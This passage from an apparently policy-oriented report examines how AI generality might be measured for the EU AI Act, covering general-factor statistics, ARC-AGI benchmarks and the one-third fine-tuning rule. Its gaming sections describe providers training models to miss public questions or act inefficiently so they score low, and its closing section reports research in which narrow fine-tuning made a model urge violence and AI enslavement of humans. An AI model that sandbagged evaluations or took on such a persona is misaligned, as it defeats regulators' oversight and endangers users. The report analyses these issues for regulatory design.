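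Zhu used release date because developers of leading models now rarely publish parameter counts. Adjusting every benchmark for release date lowered the first factor's share of common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to 59.6%. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 5.3-point rise to a 32.7-point fall. Newer models are also genuinely more capable, so the adjustment removes real progress along with any other effect of time.

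In a second test, Zhu hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or agent work, a simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods, and it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which predicted less accurately overall. So a single number probably loses some information about language models, but not much if the aim is only to rank them.

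Krakauer thinks the general factor is breaking up. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer attributes this to reasoning models, which improved more at mathematics than at recalling facts. But the later group contains only four models, which can differ along at most three dimensions, so the first component would account for at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random. Zhu's much larger sample from 2026 still has one dominant factor, which makes a general break-up unlikely.

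### Saturation and gaming

Hobbhahn and colleagues would drop a benchmark as saturated once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. This rule is strict because errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%, so they would let the regulator lower the ceiling in such cases.

Krakauer uses a looser standard of 90%, which most of the proposed benchmarks have reached:

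- HumanEval and MATH level 5 are saturated. o3-mini had already scored 97.0% and 95.2% on them in early 2025.
- GPQA Diamond is saturated too. Krakauer's fitted curve for the best models levels off at 92%.
- MMLU-Pro was possibly "almost saturated" in 2025, according to Hobbhahn and colleagues, and almost certainly is by now.
- SWE-bench Verified lasted longer, but Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 81% of it in November 2025, and developers have released much stronger models since.

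MLE-bench may have more room left, but one benchmark cannot support a general factor.

Saturation can also distort the weights. In the formula, a benchmark's weight is its loading divided by its standard deviation. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight mainly because the 33 models differed less on it, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with 24 for HumanEval. If a regulator recalculated the weights using only leading models, whose HumanEval scores differed by about two points, each HumanEval point would count about 12 times as much, assuming the same loading. A few mislabelled exercises could then decide the ranking. Keeping weak models in the table prevents this, and Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend including models with a wide range of performance.

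The other proposed remedy is to revise the benchmarks, the threshold and the testing instructions every six months. The threshold would rise as the best models improve, because the Act's standard for high-impact capabilities is relative. A model could therefore lose the systemic-risk label without becoming less dangerous.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index handles the replacement of benchmarks more smoothly. It uses a method by Ho and colleagues (2025), who placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is:

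expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results link the two, and the index can continue after the old one saturates. But the method assumes that one dimension is enough, so a high index value is no evidence that a model is broad.

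The JRC score would be easiest to game at the first stage. A provider that wanted to avoid the label would only have to get its model to score below 65% on MMLU-Pro, regardless of what else the model could do. The questions are public, so the provider could train the model to miss some of them. It could also test the model under poor conditions, and DeepSeek-R1's result shows how much a token limit can lower a score. The proposed instructions for the question-and-answer benchmarks specify step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples and a fixed level of randomness, but they don't set a minimum number of tokens.

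Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest several defences, including a ban on training on the test questions, possibly some hidden questions, and a rule that the regulator's own result prevails if it is substantially better under the same method. They also expect a low score to hurt a provider's reputation. That should deter companies that sell to the public from submitting low scores, but a provider could advertise results from a more generous test setup and submit the lower ones. Training on public questions can also raise scores, as with ADeLe.

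Choosing the benchmarks is another way to influence the outcome. The proposal would leave this choice to the authority, possibly with a group of experts. It suggests that signs of a widely accepted benchmark include more than 100 citations and regular use by AI companies, which favours the benchmarks on which developers already compete.

### A general factor does not make a model general

A strong general factor describes how models in a population differ from one another. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) points out that it does not show that any one model is broad.

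Suppose a researcher tests 50 calculator programs on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Programs that are better at one operation are better at the others, so the first component might account for 95% of the variance, but the programs can only do arithmetic. Now suppose the researcher tests 50 chatbots that all do hundreds of office tasks to almost the same standard and differ only by chance. Their scores on different tasks will hardly correlate, so there will be no general factor, even though every chatbot is broad.

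A study of 496 people solving mazes had a similar result. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found that some people were very consistent, solving the easier mazes and failing only the harder ones.

The studies of AI models also cover only language models. A speech-transcription model cannot take MMLU-Pro, so it is missing from the data, and the statistics cannot be used to judge how narrow it is. That may be acceptable for the systemic-risk label, which presupposes that a model is general-purpose, but it makes the general factor nearly useless for the basic label, where the difficult cases are specialised models.

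### Measuring how success falls with difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues propose a measure of generality that needs results from only one model. They sort tasks by difficulty, h, and plot ψ(h), the share of tasks at that difficulty that the model gets right. ADeLe fits a curve of this kind for each ability. No system with limited resources can do everything, so they call a system fully general if it does every task up to some level of difficulty. A specialist might do some very hard tasks and fail some easy ones.

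They summarise the curve with two numbers. Capability is the area under it:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

Spread measures how far the curve departs from a clean drop:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), where M = ∫ h × ψ(h) dh

M is larger when more of the model's successes are on hard tasks. Generality is 1/S, where S is the spread, so a model with a smaller spread is more general.

Take two models and a test with equally many tasks at every difficulty from 0 to 10.

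| Model | Success rate | Mean score | Ψ | M | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% up to difficulty 6, then 0% | 60% | 6 | 18 | √(36 − 36) = 0 |
| B | 60% at every difficulty | 60% | 6 | 30 | √(60 − 36) ≈ 4.9 |

These models have the same average but different spreads. A more realistic model that got 90% of the easier half right and 30% of the harder half would also average 60%, with a spread of 3.

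Model B may do every task in three fields out of five and none in the other two. Its spread would reflect this gap without anyone having to define or count the fields, which was the main difficulty with counting tasks. But the spread would be the same if B were an unreliable generalist that got a random 60% right in each of the five fields. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would have to repeat the questions or sort them by field after all.

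Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that completed series of letters. Two programs that relied on arithmetic patterns had high capability but lower generality than most of the people. The programs solved some difficult series that fitted those patterns but failed simple ones that didn't.

The result still depends on which tasks the evaluator includes. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) describes an ordinary pocket calculator as general for multiplication, even though it fails when numbers are too long. A calculator that multiplied only even numbers would not be general. On a test of multiplication, the ordinary calculator could have a spread of zero, like model A. A regulator would therefore need a broad set of tasks before treating a small spread as evidence of generality under the Act.

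*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should replace "intelligence" with generality. It also uses the curve ψ(h), but defines spread as the dispersion of successes around their average difficulty. By that formula, a model that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 6 has a larger spread than one that succeeds at every task up to difficulty 3, so it counts as less general just for being more capable. The 2021 version gives both models a spread of zero, so it is the better choice for separating generality from capability.

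### Failures on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests the easy end of the curve with 544 questions in 136 families, each with one original question and three close variants. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues ran every question six times on each of 18 models and used the results to estimate how often a model would get a whole family right, which means answering correctly on all 16 attempts, four per question.

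| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The repeated runs help with the ambiguity about model B. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, its 2.2% error rate would give it a perfect record on only about 70% of families. It actually has a perfect record on 92.4%, so its errors cluster on particular questions, which it gets wrong almost every time. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always failed and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

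About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. A general factor based on text benchmarks would largely miss this weakness. Zhu, for example, had to leave out the only benchmark with images because too few models had scores on it. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks, but also large gaps between performance on text and on images. In a game of finding tokens hidden in boxes, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when it received a text description along with the image.

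Even within vision, the strongest model overall isn't the strongest at everything. *HumanSightBench* (2026) tests 21 visual abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first or tied for first in 14 of them but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colours.

Humanity's First Exam cannot show how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their trial group had got wrong. The questions were also not easy for everyone, since individual people answered 90.8% of the original ones correctly, a lower share than the best models got on the whole test. This was despite a requirement that at least three of four people could answer each question. People didn't have to repeat the questions, so the last column of the table has no human figure.

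The human results suggest that measures of spread depend on whose difficulty ranking is used. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so types that people found harder tended to be easier for models. People did worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. If an evaluator sorted these tasks by human difficulty, a capable model would look like a specialist because it would fail many tasks ranked as easy and pass many ranked as hard. Sorting by the models' own success rates would give a tidier curve, but the result would again depend on which models the evaluator had tested. Difficulty measures based on the task itself, such as the length of a number to multiply, avoid both problems but are hard to compare between, say, translation and programming.

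The scores also depend on how long a model reasons. Kelly and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Carbon's figure for all 16 attempts on mathematical and algorithmic questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1% at a low reasoning setting, while its result on vision questions hardly changed. A legal test using these scores would have to fix the reasoning setting, as it would with GDPval and ADeLe.

### Separate ratings for performance and generality

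*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) separates performance from generality in a grid. One axis rates performance, and the other divides systems into narrow and general. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
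| Competent | At least the median skilled adult | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

The 2023 entries illustrate the distinction well. The chess program Stockfish is at the top of the narrow column, and the first ChatGPT is near the bottom of the general one, though today's leading models would rank far higher. Under a single general score, ChatGPT's modest performance would tend to count as a lack of generality, much as the ability threshold of 4.0 excluded GPT-3.5 Turbo.

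The two axes also fit the AI Act's two labels. The basic label depends mainly on the column, though a model must also perform well enough to satisfy the word "competently". The systemic-risk label applies only to models in the general column and then depends largely on the row, so a score like the one from Hobbhahn and colleagues could be useful there.

However, the grid has only two columns and no numerical boundary between them. Morris and colleagues describe a general system as one that handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills, which is about as precise as Article 3(63). They also left it to future work to develop the tests needed to apply the grid. The requirement to learn new skills covers an ability that familiar benchmarks can easily miss, because a model may have seen thousands of similar questions in training.

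## Testing how a model handles unfamiliar tasks: the ARC-AGI benchmarks

A high score on a familiar kind of question may reflect little more than how much a developer spent preparing for it. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can reach almost any level of skill at a task, either by writing their own knowledge of it into a program or by adding training data. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles for that purpose. The puzzles grew into the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which are probably the best-known tests of transfer, meaning how well a model does on tasks unlike those in its training.

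### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet's simplest example is a lookup table, a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with a good move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. Such a program could master any game for which its developer can generate unlimited examples, but it would be useless at every other game. OpenAI Five trained on 45,000 years' worth of play in the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its release to the public, weaker players found strategies that reliably beat it.

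Skill is much better evidence of general ability in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it and could presumably have learned many other things. A chess program's skill comes from the general ability of the engineers who wrote it. Chollet therefore wants tasks that are new to both the system and its developer, since a developer who knows a task can solve it and put the solution into the program.

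Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition has four parts besides skill itself:

- Scope: the tasks on which the evaluator compares systems, each with a value for how much it matters.
- Priors: the relevant information a system has before it starts learning a task.
- Experience: the relevant information it takes in while learning. Noise and repetition of what it already knows don't count.
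- Generalisation difficulty: how much the solution has to differ from the simplest program that would have worked in training.

For example, suppose a program must learn to label numbers as true or false, and its training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The shortest rule that fits them is "true if above zero". This rule fails on the test number, −0.1, which is also true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets the right answer.

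Leaving aside the averaging over possible courses of training, each task contributes:

value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)

For example, suppose two systems each start with priors of 0.2 and become equally skilled at a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The fraction is 0.6 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.5 for a system that needed experience of 0.2, and 0.6 / (0.2 + 1.0) = 0.5 for one that needed experience of 1.0.

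Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because Chollet defines them using algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given result. No general method can find that length. An evaluator may find a short program but usually cannot prove that no shorter one exists. For a language model, the priors would also include everything relevant it had learned from trillions of tokens of text.

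The formula also averages over the tasks in the scope, so a wider scope doesn't by itself raise the result. A system that learned one small family of tasks very efficiently could score higher than one that learned thousands of tasks slowly. As with counting tasks, someone still has to choose the tasks and their values.

### Earlier measures of transfer

In *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence* (2021), Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues tried to turn Chollet's definition into a number a computer can calculate, the "g-index". They give a model a task in English, such as searching the web and saving the results, and the model builds a program from ready-made blocks. Software then compares the program's structure with a reference solution. They calculate the generalisation difficulty by making the same comparison with the most similar tasks in the training set.

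The g-index never became a standard test. It requires a known training set, which is impractical for a model trained on much of the internet. It can also give a correct program a lower score for having an unusual structure, although Venkatasubramanian and colleagues restricted the available blocks to make that less likely.

Google researchers released the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark in 2019. It tests how well an image model transfers what it has learned to 19 varied tasks, usually with 1,000 labelled examples of each. Researchers still use it to compare fine-tuning methods, but it covers only images, and 1,000 examples is a lot of experience by Chollet's standards.

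### A puzzle with an unstated rule

The puzzles in Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) have about three examples each on average. Each example has an input grid and an output grid, up to 30 squares wide and high, with up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Here is a simplified version of one puzzle, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares.

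```
             Input       Output
Example 1    R . . B     . . R B
             . . . .     . . . .
             . . . .     . . . .
```

Example 2    . R . .     . . . .
             . . . .     . R . .
             . B . .     . B . .

Test         . . . .     ?
             B . . R
             . . . .
```

Most people see that the red square moves towards the blue one until they touch, so in the test the red square ends up immediately to the right of the blue one. A program that had learned "move red right or down" would fit both examples but fail the test.

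The original set had 1,000 puzzles, including 200 that Chollet kept private. A solver had three attempts at each test grid and had to get every square right. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only ideas that people seem to have from birth or soon after, such as objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. Chollet thought a program with human-level results could probably learn a wide range of useful tasks from a few demonstrations, but called this "highly speculative". Nobody had shown that scores predicted performance on anything else, and Chollet warned that the puzzles might be solvable by shortcuts.

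### Three versions and their scores

According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the benchmarks, the best score on the first version was 20% at the start and had reached only 34% when a yearly competition began in June 2024. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. Scores then rose faster with models that reason at length before they answer, and OpenAI's o3 set a new record in December 2024. ARC Prize's table of model scores, *Results*, has ten entries from June to November 2026 with exactly 98.5%, so the first version no longer separates the leading models.

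ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules more complex, often by combining several. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public without special training. The best models scored below 5% in May 2025, and the winner of that year's competition reached 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score a year later was 91.25%.

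ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games that have no instructions. A model has to find out what its actions do and what the goal is, which resembles an improvement Chollet had suggested in 2019. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains the scoring, which compares the number of actions with a human baseline. For each completed level:

score = (human actions / model actions)²

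A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A single level can score up to 115%, but the overall score cannot exceed 100%.

| Version | Launch | Early result | Best result for a general model in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 20% | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Below 5% (May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) |
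| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Below 1% (GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7) | 100% or 81.2%, depending on the test setup |

The early result for the third version comes from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, and the 95.8% figure from ARC Prize's *Results*.

### How much depends on the software around the model

The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes two ways that ARC Prize tests models on the third version. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other setup, called a provider adapter, preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work.

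| Model | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had the best standard result in early December 2026, with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

The gap raises a legal problem, because the EU AI Act's general-purpose label applies only to the model. NVIDIA (2026) raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100% by building an agent system around it. One could argue that the model already had the ability, or that NVIDIA's software supplied part of it. The Act doesn't settle which setup a regulator should use. With a pass mark between 50% and 97%, that choice would determine whether Gemini 4 Argon passes.

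Cost varies just as much. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the 62.7% result at about $26,000 and the 99.9% result at about $19,000. More reasoning lowered the total cost of the standard test. At medium effort, the model scored 38.6% and cost about $48,000 because it took more actions, each of which required another call to the model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system that scored 100% for $2,986 on the public games, which anyone can study in advance.

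### High scores without breadth, and breadth without high scores

Small systems built only for these puzzles can outscore broad models on the first two versions of ARC-AGI. The table combines results from public and hidden puzzles, so small differences in score mean little.

| System | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | Puzzles only | About 45% | About 8% |
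| Vakde's small model | Puzzles only | 44% | 7% |
| CompressARC | Puzzles only | 20–34% | About 4% |
| Unnamed model, 76 million parameters | Puzzles only | – | 35.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | General | 53.5% | 10.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | General | 22.7% | 1.9% |

The Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC won prizes in the 2025 paper competition, and ARC Prize notes that CompressARC used no pretraining or outside data. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by Vakde, describes the second system in the table, which turns each pair of grids into a sequence of tokens and trains a small model from scratch. The training data includes the practice puzzles and the worked examples from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card and used roughly 10^18 FLOP at most, a hundred-thousandth of the Commission's threshold for a general-purpose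 model.

These systems produce only coloured grids. Vakde's model cannot write a letter, but a regulator who used its 44% score to measure generality would rank it above Nemotron. The method behind a puzzle solver may still have wider uses. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program without a neural network that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. They then adapted it to recover equations from scientific data, but this required a separate version.

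Small puzzle solvers fit Chollet's definition rather well. They solve some new puzzles with little prior information and few examples, so they are efficient within a very small scope. The leading language models get higher scores after training on far more text and code, some of which may have helped with the puzzles. A puzzle score doesn't measure how much preparation a system had or how many other things it could learn, so it cannot be used as a measure of generality.

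Broad models have also scored badly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. Yet ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at only 7.78% on the third version. OpenAI tripled its own score by letting the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The test conditions partly caused the low score, but even a fair score of 7.78% would not have made the model narrow.

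Success on one kind of unfamiliar task also doesn't guarantee success on another, as the scores in ARC Prize's table show.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.5% | 89.2% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |

Inkling 2 Small could infer rules from grids it had never seen but made almost no progress when it had to discover the rules by acting. The table doesn't list the setup for each result, so differences in setup may explain part of the variation. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) treats the versions of ARC-AGI as complementary diagnostic tests rather than as a definition of reasoning, which seems right.

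A high score on the hidden games is still informative when a model wasn't built for them. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize found that it had turned the games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. If other evidence already shows that a model is broad, a result like this shows that it can also adapt quickly to some new situations. But every game is turn-based and abstract, so the result is little evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar legal system or a new laboratory method.

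### Practice, compute and hidden tests

Chollet wanted puzzles that are hard to generate automatically, so that developers could not practise on unlimited examples. Developers have generated large numbers of practice puzzles anyway, and Vakde writes that every concept in the first version's evaluation puzzles also appears in its training set. A developer can therefore cover the ideas behind the test without seeing it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a newer approach that starts from an open general-purpose language model with 176 billion parameters, shrinks it to fit the competition's hardware and adds a lot of software for testing hypotheses. The best versions scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. Some of Frieder's entries used further training on recorded attempts.

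More computing power per question can also raise scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the third version's scoring counts only actions in the game, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without a penalty. GPT-6 Astra's standard score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. As with GDPval and ADeLe, a legal test would have to fix these settings, and probably a budget too.

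Keeping tasks hidden is the main way to prevent models from practising on them. ARC Prize keeps a "semi-private" set for testing commercial models and a fully private set for its competition. To test a commercial model, it normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, where someone could in principle record them. Competition entries avoid that risk by running offline, but ARC Prize requires entrants to publish their solutions as open source. Companies that keep their models closed therefore don't take the most secure version of the test. The Commission can demand access to a model for an evaluation, so it could run a private test that ARC Prize, which relies on voluntary participation, cannot.

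Keeping the test tasks secret does not stop a provider from deliberately getting a low score. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that completes a level but takes three times as many actions as the human baseline scores about 11% for that level. A provider could train a model to explore slightly too long, and an evaluator would find it hard to distinguish this from ordinary inefficiency. Choosing the standard setup over the provider adapter would also lower the score, without any change to the model.

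### A threshold that needs new tasks

A test of novelty becomes less useful as people become familiar with it. ARC Prize therefore says that its benchmarks "must advance" with the leading models. It aims to measure the remaining gap between current AI and human learning, so it keeps looking for tasks that models cannot yet do. Models took about five years to come close to human results on the first version, but they scored 99.9% on the third just over five months after its launch. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release a fourth version, about inventing new ideas, in early 2027.

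This suits research but would cause trouble in a law. Suppose the EU had decided in June 2024 that a model was general if it scored 50% on the first version. The record was then 34%, so no system would have passed, and the rules would not have covered the models behind ChatGPT. Of the models in ARC Prize's table from June to November 2026 with a score on that version, all but Nemotron would pass. If the EU then applied the 50% threshold to the third version to keep the test novel, only seven of the 19 entries with a score would pass, and the other 12 would no longer count as general.

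A regulator could keep the difficulty constant by writing new puzzles of the same kind each year, but developers would gradually adapt to that kind of puzzle. If the regulator changed the kind of task instead, it would have to show that the new test was as hard as the old one. Chollet admitted in 2019 that ARC had no measure of its own generalisation difficulty. Human testing helps the foundation check that people can do the tasks, but tasks that are equally easy for people can differ greatly in difficulty for models.

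### Uses that nobody foresaw

Transfer is relevant to one of the reasons for regulating general models, which is that people may discover some of a model's uses only after its release. A list of tasks can contain only uses that somebody has thought of. Chollet makes a similar point about engineering. He argues that measuring a system's skill at a task is enough if the system will only ever do that task, but inadequate if it has to deal with "unknown unknowns".

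However, the ARC-AGI tests are a weak guide to which unforeseen uses would be dangerous, because they deliberately exclude specialist knowledge. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would need a model that knew a lot of biology, but it wouldn't have to be good at visual puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to agents that act without close supervision, since it tests exploration, goal-setting and planning. An agent needs much the same abilities to find its way around an unfamiliar computer network. It is therefore plausible that game scores are linked to performance on realistic tasks, but establishing this would require comparing the two.

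Chollet's method might be more useful to regulators than the puzzles themselves. To test skilled game-playing programs, he suggested that an independent evaluator create new variants of the game, keep them from the developers, and measure how much experience a program needs to master each one. The AI Office could ask specialists to write unfamiliar tasks in fields such as cybersecurity or chemistry, supply the background knowledge a model needs, and record how quickly it learns. The specialists would have to write new tasks for every round of testing. The results would be more useful for deciding which models to examine more closely than for drawing a permanent line between general and narrow models.

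## Measuring how cheaply a model can be adapted

A company that wants software for sorting customer complaints usually takes an existing model and trains it a little further on its own examples, rather than training a new one from scratch. If a few hundred examples are enough for this job, and for each of many unrelated ones, that is good evidence that the model was general to begin with. The same practice raises the legal question of when the company becomes responsible for the model it has changed.

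### The one-third rule

Under Recital 97 of the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when the company that did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces part of the uncertainty to the Act's lack of a clear definition of an AI model. In its guidelines, the European Commission treats the company as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

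Very little fine-tuning comes close. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and a company that fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, the usual formula gives:

original training ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP

fine-tuning ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 4.2 × 10^17 FLOP

The fine-tuning takes less than a millionth of the original compute. It would have to be 500,000 times larger to reach a third.

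The number of parameters appears in both lines and cancels out, so for ordinary fine-tuning the rule compares amounts of text. The Commission wanted this because a fixed threshold would have treated large and small models differently. But the rule still treats models differently if they were trained on different amounts of text. A company that modifies the Commission's Model C, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, would have to train it on another 12 trillion to become a provider. For a model of the same size trained on 3 trillion tokens, one trillion more would be enough.

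A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute must use a fixed figure instead. This is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the fixed figure is about a sixth of what a third of its actual compute would be, so customers face a stricter rule when a developer keeps its compute secret.

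A new provider that has modified an existing model has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider takes on the full set of safety duties.

The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. The coding company Cursor may be one of the exceptions. It built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. One of Cursor's vice-presidents said that only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The added training therefore used about three times the base model's compute, or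 nine times the Commission's threshold. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same base, Cursor puts the added share at 85%. Some of this compute may not count, because reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to generate attempts, which the annex leaves out for the basic label. Composer 2 would still exceed the threshold if only an eighth of its added compute counted. The EU does not appear to have published a decision on Cursor's status.

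The rule is easier to avoid when several companies are involved. Three could each add 30% of the original compute in turn, nearly doubling the total, and none would exceed a third. The April 2025 draft had a partial safeguard, described in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg), under which a modifier would also have become a provider if its training took the combined compute past 10^25 FLOP. The section on modifiers in the final version omits this, so a company could now take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, add 2.5 × 10^24, and exceed the systemic-risk threshold without becoming a provider, because the modification is only 31%.

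### What a small amount of training can change

The Commission expects that a modification using a third of the original compute will change a model significantly. That is reasonable, but modifications using much less compute can also do so.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended, but in conversations unrelated to code it also began to recommend violence and claim that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. This didn't happen when the model was trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching.

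The effect is less common than these figures might suggest. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs. They also note that the original team's rate was 6%, not 20%, on 48 questions chosen in advance.

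Betley and colleagues doubted that stopping training early would prevent misalignment, because in the model they tracked, skill at the task and misalignment were not cleanly separate. Schreiber and Goldstein, however, found that stopping early avoided misalignment in five of seven affected runs while keeping at least 90% of the new skill. Their result is probably the better guide because they tested more models, but a company has to know about the problem before it can choose when to stop.

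For the one-third rule, it matters more that so little training can produce the effect at all. Schreiber and Goldstein used 5,400 examples, each only once. At 500 tokens per example, that would be 2.7 million tokens, about a quarter of the amount in the calculation above.

Such a small amount of training seems to work by bringing out something already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity, present before any fine-tuning, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training data all draw on. Suppressing the pattern during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

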